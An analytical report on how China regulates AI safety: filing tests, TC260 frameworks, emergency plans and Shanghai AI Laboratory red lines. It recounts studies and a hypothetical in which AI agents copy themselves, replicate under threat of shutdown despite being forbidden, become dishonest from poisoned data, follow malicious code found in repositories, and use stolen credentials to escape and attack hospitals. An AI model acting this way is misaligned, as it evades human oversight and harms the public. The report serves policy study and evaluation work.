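None of the 31 risks concerns a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, copies itself to another server, deceives its developers or resists being shut down. Some dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, could still fail as terrorism or harm to health. But the examiner would mark them as unacceptable content without testing how much the model could actually help an attacker. Some of the security requirements come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Developers must check their models for hidden backdoors, and a service used in critical infrastructure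 or automatic control needs protection suited to the danger. None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold for dangerous abilities.

The 2024 document did address such dangers. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no tests or passing scores for these risks, and the requirements of the 2025 standard omit the passage. TC260 has since covered these dangers in more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding.

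The tests' scoring would also work badly for catastrophic risks. A pass rate of 90 per cent may be reasonable for defamation or bad medical advice, where a single failure does limited damage, but it would be absurd for a model that gives a terrorist a working recipe one time in ten. The score is also an average over all the risks. If a risk had the minimum 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a model could fail them all and still score about 97.5 per cent. A red line in the farmland sense would need a separate pass mark for each catastrophic risk.

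### Is "AI safety" in China mainly political security?

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in 2025 that Western observers had been too quick to see a consensus with China on AI safety. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had pointed to signs, including a safety pledge by 17 Chinese companies, that the Chinese worried about the same dangers. Colville replied that ten of those companies had also helped to define "AI safety" in the new standard, where violations of core socialist values head the list of risks. On this reading, the *anquan* that Chinese companies promise to protect is first of all political security.

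Colville's best evidence is a set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard and marketed as a supplement to it. In these questions, advocating human rights can be a threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity, and academic research or public art can count as extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models answered with stock statements about how well the government protects the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted official ones.

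The sample questions are not part of the standard, and a handful of chatbot answers don't reveal what else the companies test for. Colville also overstates the contrast between the Chinese tests and standard ones on matters such as suicide and radicalisation, since the 31 risks include extremism and harm to mental health. Only about three of the 31 directly concern threats to the state and the political system. Discrimination gets as many questions per risk as political content, though half as many keywords. But he is right that political content takes priority. It comes first in both the rule and the standard, and the tests check whether a model handles China's political system acceptably but not whether it can help with a bioweapon. That ordering fits the holistic outlook, which puts political security first, although neither the Interim Measures nor the standard's requirements cite the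 doctrine.

Zhang and colleagues accept that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, but see them as a foundation for broader regulation. Regulators already require an assessment before launch, monitoring afterwards and a quick response to problems, and they have shown that they will set numerical thresholds. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specified safeguards if its models reach given levels of dangerous ability.

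This seems right about the institutions. The CAC can already delay a launch and demand information about training, which many governments cannot do. TC260 could add a test of whether models help with bioweapons by revising a standard, without waiting for the legislature. Chinese institutes also have some practice with tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, assessed 15 code-generation models and rated two as high risk. One of the institute's concerns was how often an amateur could get complete attack code out of a model.

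The testing methods would have to change much more. The existing pass marks measure how acceptable a model's answers are and reveal little about what it can do, although Zhang and colleagues call these thresholds "capability-based". Testing for a dangerous ability requires specialists who try hard to draw it out, often with tools and over many steps. A company cannot do this with a bank of questions and a keyword list. The timing is also wrong for loss of control, because filing takes place when a service opens to the public, and a model that can escape its developers might do so during training or internal use. Article 2 leaves both outside the measures, so regulators would have to extend the rule itself as well as the tests to cover that danger.

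### A comprehensive AI law

China does not have a national AI law, though one could set limits on development as well as on public services. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Chambers describes a shift away from a single law. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a newsletter on the Chinese legislature, Changhao found no meaningful news of the draft law in the committees' 2025 reports.

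Officials' statements about AI legislation became more encouraging in 2026. In March, the head of the legislature, Zhao Leji, promised more research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May, the State Council undertook to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a summary of that year's official plans, names bills on subjects including childcare and road traffic, and none on AI.

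Some Chinese lawyers defend the practice of regulating particular uses of AI first and writing a general law when conditions are ready. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University argue that AI does such different things in different industries that a general law written now would be too vague. In the meantime, they would raise the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment to a higher legal rank, which would make them easier to enforce. They also want legislation to set "clear safety red lines" while leaving room for experiment, but they do not say where the lines should be. Their priorities for the next three to five years are mostly about data, computing power and liability.

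Local governments are also writing AI regulations. Hangzhou and Xiamen both published drafts in July 2026, with titles about promoting the AI industry. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the official news magazine 瞭望, presents such local rules as a way to explore how to regulate AI safety nationally.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Such standards could cover training and internal use, but Wang gave no date and named no dangerous capability. Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session at which it adopted a law on Antarctica and amended 15 others, including the Emergency Response Law. Xinhua's report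 on the session, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), includes only one item about AI, the ratification of an agreement to set up an international AI organisation.

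## How does official guidance plan for AI catastrophes and loss of control?

Chinese officials plan for AI catastrophes mainly in guidance that companies don't have to follow. Since 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a guide to handling AI emergencies and three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The national emergency plan, which is addressed to officials, has covered AI since February 2025. These documents discuss biological weapons and runaway AI far more openly than the filing rules do, but they seldom specify when someone must act.

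In August 2024, shortly before the first framework appeared, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen said China would hold safety "bottom lines" by developing standards for safety testing and emergency response, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. His examples of misuse were leaked personal information, fake information and infringed intellectual property, all ordinary harms.

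### The first framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in Chinese and English in September 2024. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as opaque models and poisoned data, and those that arise from its use. Many of these risks also appear in the filing tests. Besides weapons, the framework covers foreign export restrictions that cut off chips and content that threatens "ideological security".

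They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also saw a risk that AI would one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

TC260 advised developers to guard against weapons misuse by keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, removing features that people might abuse and tracing who ends up using a system. It gave much less advice on loss of control. A table at the end of the framework pairs each risk with technical measures, but lists only one for uncontrollable AI. It says that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and public safety should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help a power grid that depends on AI, but they would not cover an experimental model in a company's laboratory,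 where loss of control could well begin.

The closest thing to a red line in version 1.0 is a proposal to register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". Such systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold. A developer whose system reached it would have to register the system but could keep working on it.

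None of the doctrine's three main phrases appears in the English text. The drafters instead started from "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase from Chinese diplomacy, and from equal emphasis on development and security. They also told readers to prioritise innovation. The link between the framework and bottom-line thinking is therefore an inference, though Zhuang's remark makes it a reasonable one.

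### What changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 has updated the framework every September, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the main changes of 2025. The drafters added a scale for grading risks and a third class of risk, called "derivative", which covers AI's wider effects on society, such as job losses, pressure on energy supplies and damage to education. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but the text of that version has two.)

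Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third version on 14 September 2026. TC260 had again worked under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | The same three |
| Loss of control | One risk on the list | Also a governing principle | Principle kept; new warning about self-improving AI |
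| Grading | Proposed, without levels | Five levels, three factors | Principles in an appendix |
| New emphasis | – | Open-source models, jobs | AI agents and robots |
| Binding on companies | No | No | No |

Version 2.0 adds a principle that combines trustworthy use of AI with preventing loss of control. In an appendix, the drafters called for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. They also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes a commentary on the CAC's website by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Wang wrote that the framework guards the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, but did not say which matters most. The term "bottom line" here comes from Wang, although the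 regulator chose to publish the commentary.

Version 2.0 changed the description of the dangers less than much of the commentary implies. The drafters now wrote that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence could not be ruled out, but they feared the same consequences as in 2024: AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. They also repeated the 2024 warning about weapons, adding an explanation of how the danger arises. According to Jiang, they noted that developers train models on broad data that may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can look up more with retrieval tools.

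They called this "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. In the framework, "loss of control" can therefore mean either that operators lose control of an AI or that the state loses control of weapons knowledge.

The proposed remedy for weapons knowledge was still to exclude sensitive data from training. This can help, but no developer will remove all basic chemistry and biology, because they are useful for medicine as well as for weapons. Cleaning the training data also doesn't affect what a model looks up later.

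Open-source models received much more attention in 2025. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, files that anyone can download, run and alter. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source models. It warns that flaws in a popular base model spread to every product built on it, which TC260 had already noted in 2024, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposes is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment does nothing about the criminals, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

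Version 3.0 apparently went further. In a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said the drafters had listed prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. In the interviewer's words, this had "drawn red lines" (划出了红线). These lines concern what users do with a model and do not limit how capable a model may be before its developer releases it.

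The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn to optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). In 2024 the committee had placed uncontrollable AI in the future, but by 2026 it thought that one of the possible causes had appeared. The framework also notes that AI has moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and it has a new appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of AI agents.

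Testing has not kept up with official guidance. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, as saying that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Finding out whether a model would resist being shut down is harder than running these fairly ordinary tests.

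### Grading the risks

Under version 2.0, an assessor assigns an AI system one of five levels based on how intelligent it is, where people use it and how widely they use it. SESEC gives the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A homework helper with a few hundred users would presumably rank near the bottom, and an advanced system that runs a national payments network near the top.

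This approach suits dangers that grow with use, but it could miss loss of control. Suppose a company has just trained its most capable model and is still testing it in-house. The model is highly intelligent but has no public users or applications yet, so two of the three factors indicate low risk. An assessor who averaged the factors could give the model a reassuring grade at a time when an escape would be most surprising.

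Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters intended each sector's regulator to adapt it, so a bank regulator and a health regulator might set different requirements. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classification and grading. Its working title, in SESEC's translation, refers to methods for grading AI "application", which suggests that the committee was thinking more about how AI is used than about what the underlying models can do.

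### The emergency system

Since the early 2000s, China has managed emergencies under a system called "One Plan, Three Systems", which consists of written plans supported by institutions, procedures and laws. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics.

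The Central Committee and the State Council added AI to this system in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that high-level public safety plans from the same period included AI safety. Xi called for early warning and emergency response that April.

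Zhang and colleagues take the February list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which they define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. That may read too much into the list, which also includes network data security, and data leaks rarely cause deaths. Still, the plan gives officials a mandate to monitor and prepare for AI incidents. Planning for a disaster that has not yet happened is also close to what bottom-line thinking requires, whether or not a plan uses the term. But the mandate applies to officials and does not by itself require AI companies to do anything.

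TC260's own emergency guide directly addresses providers of generative AI services, though it is not binding either. The committee published a draft in December 2024 and the final text in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten types, taken from a 2023 national standard, and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. Under the guide, which follows the four phases of the emergency law, companies should prepare in advance, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* credits the guide with laying procedural and institutional foundations but notes that it only briefly mentions frontier risks.

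TC260 has defined four severity levels that apply only once something has gone wrong, but no capability thresholds, which would apply before any incident.

### A hypothetical escape

Suppose a company in Shenzhen is testing an unreleased model as an agent that maintains the company's servers. The model uses stolen credentials to open a cloud account and copies itself there. Nobody notices for four days. By then, copies on several clouds are breaking into hospital networks for more computing power, and hospitals in two provinces are turning patients away.

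The prevention phase should have come months earlier. In version 1.0, TC260 advised developers to test their models regularly, including in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and to prepare emergency plans and run drills. A company that also followed version 2.0 might have installed a circuit breaker. But version 1.0 contains no advice to test whether a model can copy itself, and sets no level of ability at which developers should stop. The filing rules do not apply yet, because the company has not offered the model to the public.

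The emergency guide recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which could catch a user who asks for malware. But the guide is for providers of AI services, and this model is not yet a service. The copying in this case would show up more clearly in network traffic and the cloud provider's account records. Zhang and colleagues want the authorities and computing providers to watch for rogue copies together, which suggests that nobody has organised this yet.

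Once the hospitals fail, the duties become much firmer. The incident is then plainly a serious cyberattack, and CAC rules in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. In the four days before the failure, however, the company would have no trigger written for loss of control, so it would have to decide for itself whether a stray copy that had harmed nobody was an emergency. The circuit breaker would not help much either, since it would stop the original model but leave the copies running.

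*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre CISS, found no agreed definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature, so an official who wanted to declare one would have no standard definition to use. The glossary distinguishes two senses of the term: a system no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer steer and manage it. Many malfunctioning chatbots would meet the first description. The Shenzhen case would fit the second only after somebody had tried and failed to stop the copies.

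In the recovery phase, the guide asks companies to assess how they responded. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, in which investigators look for causes without punishing anyone, so that engineers will admit mistakes. Such reviews would be hard to combine with a red line like the one for farmland, under which officials can be held accountable for life for a breach. A severe personal penalty deters breaches, but it also gives people a reason to hide them. Zhang and colleagues also propose updated policies and regular exercises for this phase, but no condition that a company must meet before it resumes training.

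In early 2026 many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security, and a state-backed industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it for abnormal behaviour and shut it down if they found any. Zhang and colleagues treat the episode as a limited but real instance of AI acting against its user's intentions. The authorities acted quickly, partly because they could give orders to the organisations using the agent, but they would have less control over copies running on servers abroad.

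### Adding frontier safety policies

The duties China now imposes mainly concern content and ordinary security problems, so Zhang and colleagues propose building frontier safety policies into the first two phases of emergency management. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and most emergency planning to a fire escape.

Under such a policy, a company might promise that if tests show its model can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen, it will restrict access and protect the model's files against theft before any release. Writing the promise is part of prevention, while running the tests at set intervals is part of monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare this regular testing to how China's earthquake agency tracks seismic activity. The company then has a response ready before an emergency.

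They would attach the policies to the existing filing process, in which a company already submits documents about its data and monitoring plans and then tests its model for the 31 listed risks. The company would add a frontier safety policy to those documents, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the safeguards for each. It would also test the model for dangerous abilities, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations, and report the results. Regulators could impose the thresholds or let companies choose them, as California does.

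Zhang and colleagues admit that such policies would work best for dangers people can foresee and measure, and that much depends on good tests and honest companies. The comparison with earthquakes is weakest on honesty, because a developer about to launch a product has a reason to hope that tests find nothing, while a seismologist has no such reason. The filing would also leave out models that a company keeps for internal use.

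Zhang and colleagues want the policies to be compulsory because companies can weaken voluntary ones. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Chinese developers compete just as hard and could make similar retreats if a regulator only recommended such policies.

### What guidance reveals about intent

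Drafters can easily add a catastrophe to a list of risks, so the framework's warnings do not show how much the Chinese leadership would give up to prevent one. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0 calls the framework a "technical document", in Geopolitechs' translation. The committee drew on many outside experts, and some of the passages on extreme risk may reflect their concerns more than the Party's.

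Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the framework is more than a show for foreigners. TC260 published an English version and said it was carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but it released version 2.0 at a domestic event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. More importantly, the first framework led to Chinese standards. In January 2025 the committee drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and within months those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They also think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk.

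The argument about standards is persuasive, but progress has been uneven. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed both labels for AI content and registration for systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. Labels were compulsory within a year, but after two years no binding rule requires registration. Labelling is technically easier, and earlier rules on synthetic media already covered part of it. It also serves the Party's long-standing interest in controlling information, which registering powerful models does not obviously do.

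Guidance can still affect companies before it becomes law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in the interview reposted by 华侨网 that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard for measuring companies. A developer that ignored it might face awkward questions at its next filing. This pressure works best where the guidance is specific, but the guidance on loss of control is mostly general.

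Other official signals on loss of control are mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. But *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of human-level AI, then ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Giving unlikely risks lower priority is common in risk management, but it is hard to reconcile with bottom-line thinking as Xi explained it in 2018, when he told officials to guard above all against the risks that could do the most harm.

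## How do Chinese laboratories turn red lines into tests?

TC260's guidance lists catastrophic dangers but doesn't specify a level of ability at which a developer must stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tried to set such levels in July 2025. It and Concordia AI published a non-binding *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets red and yellow lines for dangerous abilities, and the laboratory tested 18 models against them.

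Of the doctrine's three main phrases, the laboratory relies on "red line", which it uses in the technical sense. It also has its own motto, the "AI-45° Law", which means that safety and capability should improve at the same pace, like a line rising at 45 degrees. This closely resembles the Party's formula, "coordinating development and security", but the laboratory presents it as a research principle, so the link is an inference.

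### From a danger to a line

The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and "systemic" risks, such as groups of AI agents colluding in fraud. For each risk, assessors consider where people will use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. With biological weapons, for example, the user could be a novice at home or an organisation with hundreds of researchers. Help with failed experiments would probably matter more to the novice, because the organisation already has people who can work out what went wrong.

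The assessors then describe a red line, which is an unacceptable outcome, and yellow lines, which are situations that could lead to it. Test results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. The two organisations issued version 2.0 in July 2026, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Four months later Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) adapted it for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains what changes when anyone can download the model.

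| Zone | What a developer should do | If the weights will be public |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release as usual and keep monitoring | Release the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards, get authorisation and control who uses the model | Release in stages, or only to vetted users, or through the company's own servers |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

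In the yellow zone, the developer of a closed model can check users' identities, filter what they type and what the model answers, and restrict where they use it. These safeguards only work if the developer runs the model. Once the weights are public, almost the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid that training. They therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could do with it after altering it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

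### The cyberattack threshold

The laboratory's red line for cyberattacks is the easiest to trace from definition to benchmark scores. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the report on the first tests, says a model crosses this line when it can cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. It uses two benchmarks as proxies for that ability. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions and measures how much a model could help a human attacker. PACEbench measures what a model can do alone, from exploiting one known flaw to working through a network of several machines.

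Each model gets a safety score, which falls as the model gets better at cyberattacks. A model crosses the yellow line, the first warning, if it scores below 0.6 on CyBench or 0.5 on PACEbench. The laboratory's biology scores are based on error rates. If the cyber scores are too, a model would cross the yellow line by solving more than about 40 per cent of the CyBench puzzles.

None of the 18 models crossed either threshold. Most solved only puzzles that the first human team had solved in under 11 minutes, and none completed an attack through a whole network. But the laboratory based the thresholds, which it called a preliminary reference, on these same results, so staying within them is little evidence that the current models are safe. The thresholds can still be used to flag risks in later models.

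The laboratory reported in its abstract that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. But in the detailed conclusions, it wrote that it could not rule out that frontier models had done so, because its test networks were simpler than real ones and it had not tested for malware writing or advanced social engineering.

The laboratory set no score for the cyberattack red line. It considered existing benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to test for it, and wanted realistic simulations of critical infrastructure, with cybersecurity professionals making the final judgement. The report's best-known finding is that no model crossed a red line. For cyberattacks, this means that the models failed tests much easier than an attack that would cross the line. That is good evidence that they were below it, since a model that can't get through a small test network is unlikely to bring down a power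 grid. But if a model had passed those tests, the laboratory would have had no way to tell how close it was to the red line.

### Biology

The biology results were more worrying, and the threshold was less clear. The BioLP-Bench benchmark contains 800 laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes. Human experts find the critical mistake 38.4 per cent of the time, and the laboratory used that score as its threshold for concern. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44.6 per cent. On another troubleshooting test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 per cent, just below the experts' 79 per cent.

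Every model beat the experts on a third benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Even a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 73.5 per cent. The experts, two specialists who worked without outside resources, scored 60.5 per cent. The benchmark therefore no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

The laboratory concluded only that it could not rule out most models being in the yellow zone. Carrying out an experiment takes materials, equipment and practical skill, not just the ability to answer questions about it. The laboratory acknowledged that the direct way to measure the danger is an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It used benchmarks as a first check that takes fewer resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on common limits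 for the industry, has the same problem a year later. Its method shows which evidence about biological risk is missing but can't yet produce a number for policymakers.

Another weakness of the biology safety score is that it counts refusals, which an attacker can train out of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1. For hazardous knowledge, the laboratory averaged four results, two for how little the model knows and two for how often it refuses dangerous requests. R1's results average about 0.40, but only about 0.13 if the refusal results are excluded. Tse and colleagues later asked for this adjustment, which would make almost any capable open model look much more dangerous.

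Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Of 600 prompts about biological hazards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6 per cent when it reasoned step by step, DeepSeek-R1 about half and DeepSeek-V3 12.8 per cent.

### The results and the 2026 update

The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eight were Chinese and came from six developers, up from two (Alibaba and DeepSeek) in the first round.

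| Risk area | Verdict, July 2025 | Update, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model over the yellow line | 17 new attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models markedly more persuasive |
| Deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Bad data making up 1–5% of training examples enough to cause dishonesty |
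| Uncontrolled AI research | No model over the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | New test under threat of shutdown |
| Collusion | Not rated | No new tests |

The first report's overview of results assigned a zone to nearly every risk. The update's overview assigns none, and its summary describes how models behaved without sorting them by colour. The newer results are more detailed but harder to use as a warning system, because a regulator would have to work out whether GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2 had crossed a yellow line.

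In one test by Liu and colleagues, agents searching online for useful code came across repositories that contained malicious code. Between 82 and 95 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When the researchers added a written safety reminder, the success rate fell from 95 per cent to under 3 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86 to about 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88 to 87 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and from 88 to 83 for ByteDance's Doubao. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4 still succeeded 70 per cent of the time, so the split was not simply between American and Chinese models. Such a reminder would be a good yellow-zone safeguard for some models and almost useless for others.

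In another experiment, the researchers left OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours and let them rewrite their own instructions. The success rate of attacks on the agents fell by between 3 and 20 percentage points, although the researchers had expected it to rise. The drop was apparently because so many posts on the site were about security. The test included only 30 attacks, so a drop of 3 percentage points means that one fewer attack succeeded.

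Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors new models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes results from 2025, when the highest risk scores rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 for biology, 17 for chemistry and 50 for loss of control. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold", which should not be read as a red line.

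At least one other large Chinese test suite covers frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China therefore has several sets of tests, but no authority has decided which one counts.

### Fudan's self-replication claim

In December 2024, before the Shanghai framework existed, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University published a paper called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They counted a system as having crossed the line if it could make a live, separate copy of itself without human help. Scientists from China and the West had already said in a joint statement in Beijing that March that AI should not replicate itself unsupervised.

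The Fudan team put two open-weight models into software that let them plan and run commands, told them to replicate themselves, and ran the test ten times on each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B nine times. Both were less capable than the best models from OpenAI and Google, which those companies had rated as low risk for self-replication. In a follow-up in March 2025, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

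Critics had two main objections. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so the tests showed an ability to escape but no inclination to do so. The task was also fairly easy, because copying files and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator, and the models already had access to their own weights and to a computer that could run them. A model trying to spread in the real world would have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre, pay for computing power and keep running after somebody noticed. The weights of both models were also free to download, so one more copy added very little danger.

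These objections weaken the paper's title more than its results. The Fudan team showed that mid-range models could already carry out one component of self-replication, which many people had not expected. It did not show that the models could complete the whole process against resistance. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the components separately and came to a similar view. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well in 15 of 20 task groups, but the institute concluded that current models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves in the wild.

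To address the first objection, Shanghai AI Laboratory gave its agents an ordinary job, keeping an online service running as demand rose, instead of telling them to copy themselves. It then watched whether they made more copies than they should. Some agents expanded aggressively, while others respected their limits. Larger models in the same family carried more risk, but some of the most capable models behaved perfectly, so ability alone did not predict the result. Some agents replicated when threatened with shutdown, even though they had been forbidden to.

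In the February 2026 version, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources, and the agent has to keep the service available. This makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret, because an agent that starts a new copy of itself may be protecting itself or doing what its instructions require. The red line in the Beijing statement depends on human approval, and it is debatable what the humans in this test have approved. A company would need to settle that before using the test to trigger a halt.

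### GLM-5.3 and the yellow zone

Z.ai came close to applying the yellow zone in August 2026. It had trained its GLM-5.3 model for cybersecurity work and found the model so good at discovering and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai released the weights last. A year earlier, every model in the Shanghai tests had scored below the yellow line for cyber offence.

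*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cyber benchmarks, so outsiders could see some of the evidence behind the delay.

The two weeks may have helped defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. The delay could not make the released model permanently safe, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example of staging, but they give no test result that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. Without such a criterion, staging only delays the model's public release, whatever the tests find.

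Their own framework makes such a result hard to define. They recommend judging an open model partly by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing models and tools make possible. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. But it is hard to reconcile with a red line, because once one developer releases a dangerous model, the marginal risk of the next one is small, and each later developer has a reason to release theirs too. Tse and colleagues see part of the problem and warn that small increases can add up over many releases.

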